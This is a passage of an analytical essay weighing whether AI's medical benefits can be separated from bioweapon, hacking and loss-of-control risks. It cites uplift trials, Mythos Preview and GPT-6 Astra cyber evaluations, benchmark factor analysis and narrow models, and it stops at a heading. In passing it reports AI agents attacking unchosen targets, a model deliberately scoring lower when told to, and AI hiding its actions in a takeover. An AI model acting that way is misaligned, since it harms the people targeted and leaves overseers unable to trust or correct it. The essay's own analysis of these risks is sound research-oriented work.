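The smaller measures, by contrast, tended to favour the AI group. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling.

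This is the best evidence available on the physical side, but it is limited. So few participants completed the core tasks that, by the researchers' own calculation, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of doing so. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it can't show that the few who succeeded could have managed a real project. Most importantly, it tested the models of mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks.

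Whether newer models would do better depends on why the novices failed. One explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to watch someone do the work. If a lack of tacit knowledge was the main obstacle, more intelligent chatbots might not help much.

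The other explanation is that the AI was often wrong. Joe Torres, who worked on the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found frequent bad advice. They report that 2026 models advise more accurately. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), laboratory scientists argue more generally that inexperience is a weak protection against misuse. Both pieces come from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological security and might be expected to stress the danger. Still, the conversations are direct evidence of bad advice, and better models remove that obstacle, so the trial is less reassuring than its headline result.

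People who get good advice from a model may still fail at the experiment, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to be public. When the AI developer Reflection assessed its new model, it had novices write plans but didn't test whether the plans worked. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges this gap and says the company is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

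Anthropic's measurements show the same split. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 its models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, which led the company to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. A table of earlier studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. It also includes an Anthropic test in a physical laboratory that found no evidence of uplift, but the test had eight participants and could easily have missed a real effect. These results don't contradict Hong and colleagues, whose interval for a typical task also includes a doubling.

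### Known weapons and new ones

The system cards (safety reports) that Anthropic publishes with its 2026 models use separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with novel ones (CB-2).

To help with a known weapon, an AI mostly has to teach and troubleshoot, because the science already exists. A novel weapon requires original research, which is much closer to the work of Amodei's virtual biologist.

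There is little sign that AI can design a new human pathogen from start to finish. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews what specialised and general models can design, including working proteins and complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. But it reports that no published study has shown an AI designing a new human pathogen that experiments then confirmed. It also stresses that a new genetic sequence is not necessarily dangerous. A dangerous one would need several properties at once, and each is a separate technical achievement.

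### What an attacker can skip

A new medicine has to work, but it also has to be safe, win approval, be manufactured consistently and reach patients whose insurers or governments will pay for it. An attacker needs a weapon that works but can ignore the other requirements. Amodei adds that a contagious agent spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across a whole population.

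But an attacker has more trouble getting materials, and companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for. An attacker also has to work in secret, whereas a drug company can hire experts, ask a rival's former employees for advice and publish its failures. Drug research can tolerate many failures because one good candidate is enough, but an attack needs every step to work. If an attack has five steps, each with an even chance of working, all five will succeed only about 3 times in 100, though a patient attacker can try again.

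Amodei thinks the best objection to his fears is that the disturbed people who would gain most from AI's help may lack the patience for a project that takes months. David Manheim, interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, says most people don't want to commit terrorism because "they're busy". Amodei considers this flimsy protection. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk over several years and millions of people.

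Because of these remaining obstacles, a large uplift need not mean an equally large rise in risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what would follow if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only judgement, and the forecasters who had predicted the original trial overestimated success in both groups, predicting 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. But it seems reasonable to expect the risk of an outbreak to rise by less than novices' success.

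Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Chan and colleagues point out that organised groups can pool their skills and equipment to act on better information. States gain less in relative terms because they already have experts, but even a modest improvement could matter more for a state. A trial of undergraduates working alone can't measure either effect.

### Would slow adoption delay both?

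In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the computer. They argue that AI's effects depend on organisations changing the way they work, which takes decades however quickly laboratories improve the technology. Change is slowest where mistakes can kill people, because regulators and managers are cautious there. On their view, both the cures and the dangers arrive slowly, so society has time to adapt.

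Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about cures, and they agree with much of what Javorsky says about hospitals and trials. Slow adoption would also delay a government that wanted to use AI to control its population, since it would have to install and connect a great deal of equipment. But slow adoption offers much less protection against a small group with a laboratory, which has no regulator or cautious manager to satisfy, and one early adopter is enough to cause a pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the defences against such people belong outside the AI, for example in controls on materials. That fits the evidence that the physical steps are the hard ones, but it means those controls provide the protection, not slow adoption.

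Their argument is also weaker for loss of control, because the first user of a new model is the company that built it. The OpenAI agents that attacked targets nobody had chosen did so before hospitals and banks had adopted them.

### Which threshold probably comes first

AI will probably be capable enough to help with an attack using a known biological weapon before it is capable enough to produce the cures. For the attack, it has to give reliable instructions but doesn't have to discover anything, and the user supplies the intent and does the physical work. That almost certainly takes less capability than a "country of geniuses" would have. The trial gives no evidence that mid-2025 models had reached this level for novices. When models will reach it is less certain than the order, because it depends on how much of the novices' failure came from bad advice. The delay afterward also differs.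 If an AI good enough for both appeared tomorrow, an attack could come within months or a few years, while many of the cures would still be in trials.

Designing a novel weapon probably takes about as much scientific ability as developing a major cure, and the evidence doesn't suggest that either takes more. A weapon might take somewhat less, because it doesn't have to be safe or precise. But it could also take more, because someone designing one in secret can't run trials on people to find out whether it works.

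A government that wants permanent power may need much less capable AI than cures require. Amodei observes that autocrats are limited today because they depend on people to carry out their orders, and that AI could remove this limit. Watching a population and directing drones doesn't require an AI smarter than Nobel laureates, and the state already has the money, the data and the police. AI could easily reach this level before it produces cures, though the equipment would take time to build.

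Cures have the best chance of arriving before the catastrophe when the catastrophe is loss of control. An AI that takes over against human resistance has to plan over long periods, hide what it is doing and beat capable opponents. A cure doesn't need any of that if scientists direct the work. If Javorsky is right that the limits on medical progress are patients, data and incentives, extra autonomy in the AI would add fairly little, and developers could stop short of it. But if the large gains come from an AI that runs the whole research process itself, as Amodei argues, that AI would also have most of the dangerous abilities. Nobody has run a trial that compares research directed by scientists with research run by an AI, and the trials of novices in laboratories have almost no bearing on the question.

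## Have useful and dangerous abilities grown together in real models?

The best-documented case of useful and dangerous abilities growing together comes from computer security. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was very good at hacking. The company said it had not specifically trained the model for this.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Someone attacking software usually first finds a vulnerability, which is a flaw such as a missing check on incoming data, and then writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do harm. A defender also has to find the flaw, but then writes a patch to remove it.

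Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got partway to another 29. (Firefox's developers had already patched the flaws in a newer version.)

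The researchers also ran the models on about 1,000 open-source software projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters a program. They graded the worst crash from each attempt on a scale from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 reached tier 1 in about 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs.

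Carlini and colleagues write that these abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements make the model much better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them. If so, it supports the claim that learning one ability teaches the other. But outsiders can't check this without knowing what Anthropic trained the model on. Even a model "not explicitly trained" for these abilities will come across plenty of bugs, including security bugs, if it practises programming.

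Independent testing supports the hacking results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

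The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because no defenders were watching it and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial site, where it got stuck in the ordinary office systems.

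An average gain of six steps sounds much less dramatic than a rise from 2 exploits to 181, but we would expect both if a model gets steadily better at each step of a long task. As an invented example, suppose an attack has ten steps and a model completes each one 60 per cent of the time. The whole attack works about once in 165 attempts. If the model improves to 90 per cent on each step, the attack works more than one time in three. A dangerous ability can therefore appear quite suddenly even when the useful ability behind it is growing steadily. General programming ability did rise less sharply than exploitation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* quotes a post giving Mythos Preview 93.9 per cent on a well-known set of programming problems, up from 80.8 per cent for Opus 4.6.

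### Finding flaws before exploiting them

Opus 4.6 is also evidence against the inseparability claim, because for a time it gave defenders much of the benefit while being almost useless at exploiting vulnerabilities. A month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Anthropic's researchers had used it to report 112 genuine bugs to Firefox.

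Other tests show the same gap. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which starts from 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Every model tested could trigger flaws, which is enough to show that a bug is real. Mythos Preview also used 21 of the 41 to run code of its own choosing, while no other model in the same set-up did so with any. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also warns against conflating finding vulnerabilities with developing exploits.

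But the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them gives limited comfort. A skilled attacker could have written an exploit for a flaw that Opus 4.6 found, so the gap mainly reduced the danger from people who couldn't write exploits themselves. It had also largely closed by the next model. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

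### What a general factor is

Useful and dangerous abilities might be more loosely connected in other fields than in computer security. One way to investigate this is to check whether models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on all of them.

Epoch AI compared how benchmarks, or standard tests, rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

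Researchers summarise such a pattern with a general factor. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescale the columns so that every test counts equally. Then they look for the weighted total of the test scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. If this total accounts for most of the difference, they call it a general factor and can use it to give each model a single score.

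The size of the factor follows from the correlations. If there are *k* tests, and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the best single total accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

One factor covers 10 per cent of the variation in scores on ten unrelated tests, and about 76 per cent if the tests correlate with one another at 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a figure close to the second, with one factor covering 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

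Estimates of how much of the variation in models' test scores is explained by a single general factor depend on the models and tests chosen. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts it at 90 per cent, but from only 19 models and five tests, and gives 40 to 60 per cent as the usual figure for human intelligence tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

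So language models differ mainly in how good they are overall. But as the formula shows, a general factor only summarizes the correlations, so it can't be the reason for them. Krakauer makes the same distinction about human intelligence, where psychologists agree that test scores rise and fall together but have argued for a century about whether a single mental capacity causes this.

### Does dangerous knowledge follow general ability?

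General benchmarks mostly measure useful skills. To compare these with dangerous skills, researchers often use a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) explains that the questions cover knowledge closely related to hazardous information or leading up to it, because publishing the hazardous information itself would help attackers.

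*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) gave each of 26 chat models a general ability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, and checked how well that score predicted dangerous knowledge. The correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (The paper reports them as negative because it counts dangerous knowledge as a loss of safety.) The correlation for GPQA, a hard test of ordinary science, was 0.78, so dangerous knowledge tracked general ability at least as closely as useful scientific knowledge did.

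The same method also shows that some traits are only weakly linked to general ability. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse, did not improve with general ability and if anything got slightly worse. This fits the distinction between capability and propensity, since the more capable models had more dangerous knowledge but were no more reliable at withholding it.

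These models date from 2024 or earlier, and recent ones vary more than the correlations might suggest. In Reflection's November 2026 comparison on the chemistry questions, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 78.2 and 77 per cent, while Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 62.4. Beam may be weaker overall, or its training may have covered less chemistry, but the chemistry score alone isn't enough to tell which.

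The test is also a poor measure of what someone could do with a model. *The WMDP Benchmark* notes that a model with a high score may be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. A low score would be more reassuring, but only if the model gave its best answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, reports that Astra's accuracy on these questions fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent when researchers told it to do badly.

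### Why abilities can rise together and still be separable

Useful and dangerous abilities could grow together in AI models without one depending on the other, because each generation usually gets more computing power and more data than the last. Similarly, a city that doubles in size might build twice as many hospitals and twice as many prisons because it has more people and a larger budget, even though it could have built either without the other.

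Across the models whose training compute Ren and colleagues could estimate, compute had a correlation of 0.91 with dangerous biological knowledge and 0.77 with GPQA. If compute were the only thing connecting the two, we would expect them to correlate at about 0.70 (0.91 × 0.77). This estimate is rough because it treats rank correlations as ordinary ones, but it is close to the typical correlation between any two of Epoch AI's benchmarks. We would therefore see a correlation of about that size whether or not learning useful science teaches dangerous biology.

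Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, one "deep" and one "contingent", that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can't improve a model at one task without improving it at the others. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want all of them.

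The AI researcher Andrew Ng describes something closer to the contingent world. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he says that the first language models became broadly knowledgeable by training on the public web, and that progress got harder once developers had used most of it. A laboratory that wants a model to do well in some niche of healthcare or finance may now have to find or generate a lot of data for that niche and clean it. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers may build many simulated environments in which it practises a narrow set of tasks. This effort would be largely unnecessary if one general ability were enough for all these tasks. Ng still thinks that models generalise to a limited extent, and he expects this to keep contributing to progress.

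The profiles of different companies' models support the same conclusion. After the general factor, Epoch AI found a smaller second pattern, of borderline statistical significance. Models at one end were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weaker at images and advanced mathematics than their overall level would predict. The five most extreme were all versions of Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was furthest toward the other end. Epoch AI's explanation is that Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and that this did not automatically make its models good at research mathematics.

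This is relevant to the two-ability example, in which a cure needed a lot of science and little autonomy. Agentic tasks are a rough measure of autonomy, and advanced mathematics is at least related to scientific reasoning. The ratio between agentic and mathematical performance seems to vary with a developer's priorities. But this variation is small compared with the general factor, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the evidence falls far short of showing that anyone could build a model with the strong scientific ability and little autonomy that the example required.

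Krakauer reports that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent after September 2024, when developers began releasing models specialised in reasoning. This change would be important if real, but the later figure is based on only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm it.

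### Critical in hacking, but not in biology

OpenAI's ratings of GPT-6 Astra are better evidence that dangerous abilities can develop separately. The company rates its models for several kinds of severe risk, and its two main levels are High and Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

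Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that it remembered some of the published flaws from its training. Its researchers therefore tested it on 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it built a complete attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file. OpenAI assigned the rating itself, and it benefits commercially from a reputation for powerful models. But the rating also led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

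In biology and chemistry, by contrast, OpenAI rated Astra High, as a precaution. Critical there would mean, for example, helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction to look for that level, and Astra fell short on all of them. It gives comparable scores for Sol on three:

| What the model had to predict | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's provisional threshold |
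|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered viral shells form | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well coronaviruses enter cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Higher scores are better, and the Astra column shows its best result where OpenAI tested more than one version. Hacking ability rose sharply from one model to the next, but these scores barely changed, apart from some improvement on the human protein.

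The same system card reports more mixed results from SecureBio's tests of Astra. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had seen on questions about failed virology experiments, but it did about as well as Sol on a test about human pathogens. Its gain over Sol was clearer in rebuilding published AI models for biology, where Astra reached 83 per cent of the original performance and Sol reached 69 per cent. That task is largely programming, so some of the progress in biology may have come from better coding ability.

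Mythos Preview's abilities were similarly uneven. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment, says the model did not reach the company's threshold for help with novel biological weapons. It tended to overcomplicate experimental plans and couldn't reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones.

The Critical rating sets different standards for cybersecurity and biology, and nobody has shown that they are equally hard to reach. Biology may also be harder to learn by practice, because a computer can check in moments whether an exploit works, while an experiment on living cells takes days.

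A more serious problem with using the ratings against the inseparability claim is that they separate hacking from biology, but not useful biology from dangerous biology. The viral shells in the first row of the table belong to a type of virus that doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells, and OpenAI treats the test only as a stand-in for dangerous design work. A model that does poorly on the test is also worse at designing gene therapies. Likewise, an AI that can't tell whether an experiment is workable would make a poor virtual biologist for Amodei's purposes.

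### Where the link looks intrinsic

The clearest intrinsic link is in finding software flaws. A defender must know about a flaw to fix it, and an attacker needs the same knowledge to exploit it, so no change in training would remove the link. Attackers can also study a patch to learn what was wrong, then target computers whose owners haven't installed it. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can turn such known flaws into exploits.

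Laboratory troubleshooting is probably similar. If a virus won't grow in a dish, the explanation is the same whether the person asking wants to make a vaccine or a weapon. An AI could refuse to help the person who wants a weapon, but it would still have the ability to help.

Defence depends less on writing exploits. Defenders use exploits to judge how serious a flaw is, but they can patch most flaws without one, and Opus 4.6 was helpful to them while being very bad at exploitation. Still, an exploit is a program, and a difficult one takes many steps of planning and testing. It would be surprising if a model could write and debug almost any other complicated program on its own but remained very bad at writing exploits. The gap between Opus 4.6's usefulness to defenders and its skill at exploitation was probably temporary.

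The link between hacking and curing disease looks much less necessary. An AI doesn't need to be able to break into a browser to cure Alzheimer's disease. The two abilities appear in the same model because companies build one model for many kinds of customer. They manage the danger afterwards, as Anthropic does by releasing one model in two versions with different safeguards. In principle, a developer could pay for data and training in biology and leave out hacking.

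Hacking and biology both draw on programming. Modern biology involves a great deal of computing, and Astra's clearest gains in biology came on a task that was mostly code. A developer who limited a model's programming ability to keep it from hacking would probably also make it somewhat worse at biology. How much worse depends on whether the model has to write its own software or can use tools people have already built for it.

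## Can models limited to one field deliver the benefits safely?

A developer who wants cures but not hacking could build a narrow system rather than a general-purpose model with some subjects left out. A program can design proteins without being able to deceive people, use bank accounts or plan years ahead, so it never has to learn the skills that a takeover would need. Human scientists would do the planning, and the AI would supply one superhuman ability.

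*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) gives further reasons to favor models limited to one field. Such models may have fewer dangerous abilities, and it may be easier to understand how they work and verify how they behave. A collection of narrow tools might also carry less risk of loss of control, because acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills.

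### What narrow models have done for biology

AlphaFold is the best evidence for limiting models to one field. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold compares the protein's amino acid sequence with those of similar proteins in other species. If two distant positions on the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other. The model combines these clues with patterns it learned from known structures to predict the positions of the protein's atoms, and it estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

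Google DeepMind and its partners have published free AlphaFold structure predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold predicts protein structures far better than any person can, but it lacks the general abilities needed to write an email or take over a country.

Newer models can design proteins in addition to predicting their shapes. ESM is a family of protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as ChatGPT learns from text. Chan and colleagues report that one of them, ESM3, designed a working fluorescent protein, of the kind biologists use to make parts of a cell glow. It shared only 58 per cent of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein, a difference estimated to take natural evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce. Another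 model, AlphaProteo, designs proteins that stick to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Across seven targets, its designs bound 3 to 300 times as strongly as those from earlier methods.

The Evo models work with DNA. Evo 2's developers trained it on about nine trillion letters from every branch of life, but left out viruses known to infect people. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these viruses worked in the laboratory. Doctors may one day use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. But the working genomes were fairly similar to known ones, and Evo 2 reproduces the large-scale organisation of natural DNA poorly.

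These results are impressive, but none of them is a cure for a major disease. A predicted shape or a strong binder shortens one step of drug development, and the slow trials that Javorsky describes still come afterwards. AlphaFold shows that superhuman scientific ability can exist without autonomy, but that doesn't mean a set of such tools could compress decades of medicine into years.

### Suleyman's case for superintelligence in one domain

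Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, wants to go much further in the same direction. His *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* proposes AI that far outperforms people in specific domains, with real limits on its autonomy. He hopes this will deliver "almost all the benefits of AI, while avoiding the most extreme risks".

Suleyman thinks a series of domain-specific systems would be easier to contain and align than a general superintelligence. He argues that a general superintelligence would keep improving itself, so people would have to keep it safe permanently. Every company, start-up and government would have to do this, and someone would still have to deal with malicious people and "the crazy garage tinkerers". He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer.

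Suleyman's three examples are medicine, clean energy and a personal AI companion. Medicine fits his proposal best. The companion hardly fits it, because an AI that teaches any subject, takes on everyday tasks and gives personal advice has to be good at almost everything. Clean energy is somewhere in between, since he wants AI to help with batteries, new materials, supply chains and fusion power.

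He told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission", and *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. But he also planned to compete with the leading developers from the start. *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (Axios, 2025) reports that his new team would build "frontier models", meaning models as capable as the best available. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) explains that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had previously limited what he could do.

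### What Microsoft has built since

Microsoft has made the most visible progress in medicine. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, imitates a panel of doctors by having several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and argue about the diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of 304 difficult published cases, while general doctors got 36.1 per cent right. On 325 emergency cases, it scored 80.3 per cent and the doctors 46.8 per cent.

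The comparison makes the AI look somewhat better than it should, because the doctors worked alone. Inc. Russia points out that specialists or whole teams would normally handle the difficult cases. No real patients took part, though Microsoft plans to compare the system's advice with doctors' decisions at a hospital in Boston.

MAI-DxO is also not a narrow model. It is a way of organising general-purpose models, and Microsoft tried it with several companies' models. Inc. Russia gives these scores on the difficult cases:

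| General-purpose model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | nearly 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | nearly 69% |

GPT-5 without Microsoft's system beat Gemini 2.5 Flash with it, and on the emergency cases the system made little or no difference to GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* concludes that much of the progress came from better general-purpose models. The medical product is narrow, but the models inside it can also write software and answer questions about chemistry, and they keep those abilities even if Microsoft limits what a hospital uses them for.

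Microsoft is now also building its own general-purpose model. In October 2026 it announced that it had finished the first stage of training MAI-Base-2, which took 16,000 Nvidia chips and 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia* (2026). Microsoft says the model beat rival open-weight models at programming, science and mathematics. Suleyman told employees that it was stronger than the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, but only Microsoft has run that comparison. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, describes the Superintelligence team, which Ali Farhadi now leads, as building frontier models and tuning them for specific industries. That approach is very different from never giving the AI general abilities.

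Microsoft has also released more specialised models. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) announced seven on 17 November, for work such as programming, image generation and cybersecurity. Microsoft claims that the cybersecurity model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beats GPT-6 Astra on one test at less than 2 per cent of the cost per task. If this is right, specialisation has made a dangerous ability much cheaper. According to The Korea Times' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity* (2026), Microsoft will offer this model only to a limited group of customers, so it evidently doesn't assume that a specialised model is safe.

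Suleyman now puts more weight on how models behave. He told Reuters that the Hugging Face attack had made him focus on safeguards as well as performance, and that alignment was his top priority. TechRadar's *Microsoft’s AI boss warns we’re ‘crossing a threshold’* reports that Microsoft's draft code of conduct commits its models to accepting human intervention and shutdown. These commitments are sensible, but they concern what models are inclined to do, and a company would need them less if its models really were too narrow to take over.

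### A drug-discovery model in reverse

A narrow system can also help people do harm within its field. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes a model that proposed new medicines while avoiding toxic molecules. When the researchers reversed it to favor toxicity, it proposed about 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. Chan and colleagues note that these included both known agents and new ones.

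This is hard to avoid, since a model can steer away from poisons only if it can tell what is poisonous. That knowledge links the benefit to the danger, and a narrower model would still need it to design drugs.

But Urbina and colleagues only listed candidate molecules. They didn't make them, and a prediction of toxicity can be wrong. An attacker would still have to obtain ingredients, make the substance without being poisoned, store it and deliver it to victims. Even Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack fell far short of a catastrophe. A chemical weapon doesn't spread from person to person, so killing millions with one would take an enormous quantity. Although the experiment is strong evidence that a narrow model can be dual-use, it does little to show that one could cause a catastrophe.

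Narrow models of biology are more worrying because infections spread. During the COVID pandemic, researchers used protein language models to predict how the virus might evade immunity. Such predictions help people design vaccines, but they could also help someone who wanted a vaccine to fail.

Companies also have less control over many of these tools than over a chatbot. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5 per cent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The methods that developers use to make a chatbot refuse harmful requests also transfer poorly to biological models. A chatbot can detect that a user has asked for help with a murder, but a protein model receives a sequence with no information about why the user wants it.

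Most biological tools are hard for novices to use and most helpful to people who already know the field, so by themselves they do little to give disturbed amateurs the abilities of an expert. A general-purpose model could weaken this protection by operating the tools for its user. ChemCrow, for example, combined GPT-4 with specialist chemistry programs and a robotic laboratory. The safety of a narrow tool therefore depends partly on which general models are available.

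### Why a hard skill may need broad training

It may also be difficult to make a narrow system that is good enough. Michaud and colleagues studied this with an artificial puzzle.

In the easy puzzle, a neural network has to tell whether four binary digits contain an odd or an even number of 1s. The digits are hidden in a longer string, so the network also has to discover which digits count. A hard puzzle combines four easy puzzles, and the network has to answer the same question about all 16 digits. If the numbers of 1s in the four groups are 1, 2, 3 and 1, the easy answers are odd, even, odd and odd. The total is 7, so the hard answer is also odd. Anyone who can solve the easy puzzles can get the hard answer from the easy answers alone, because the total is odd whenever an odd number of groups are odd.

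Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks only on hard puzzles, and none had learned to solve them after two billion examples. They then trained 40 networks on a mixture of hard and easy puzzles, and 27 learned to solve the hard ones, typically within 200 million examples. Only a fifth of the mixture consisted of hard puzzles, so the successful networks had seen far fewer of these than the networks trained only on hard puzzles.

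The reason is that a network tracking 15 of a hard puzzle's 16 digits still does no better than a coin toss, since the last digit can reverse the answer. Training works by small improvements, and there are almost none to find when the network trains on hard puzzles alone. When easy puzzles are included, the network improves as it learns each part. Michaud and colleagues suggest that it then works out the four small answers in its first layer and combines them in the second. This fits their finding that networks with only one hidden layer learned the hard puzzle more slowly and less often, succeeding in 19 cases out of 40.

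If biology is like these puzzles, a model trained only on the hardest problems in drug design might fail, even with a vast amount of data. It might first need to learn chemistry, statistics, programming and a good deal of ordinary reasoning. This somewhat supports the view that a model must be fairly general to do strong science.

But the networks needed the *parts* of the hard puzzle, and nothing in the experiment suggests they would have benefited from unrelated puzzles. Likewise, a model might need to know chemistry to design a drug, but not how to manipulate a voter. Skills like programming and long-range planning are harder cases because they could be parts of both good science and a takeover. Michaud and colleagues also call their task "fairly contrived". AlphaFold didn't have to learn from a large library of text, and they point out that self-driving cars don't either.

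### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

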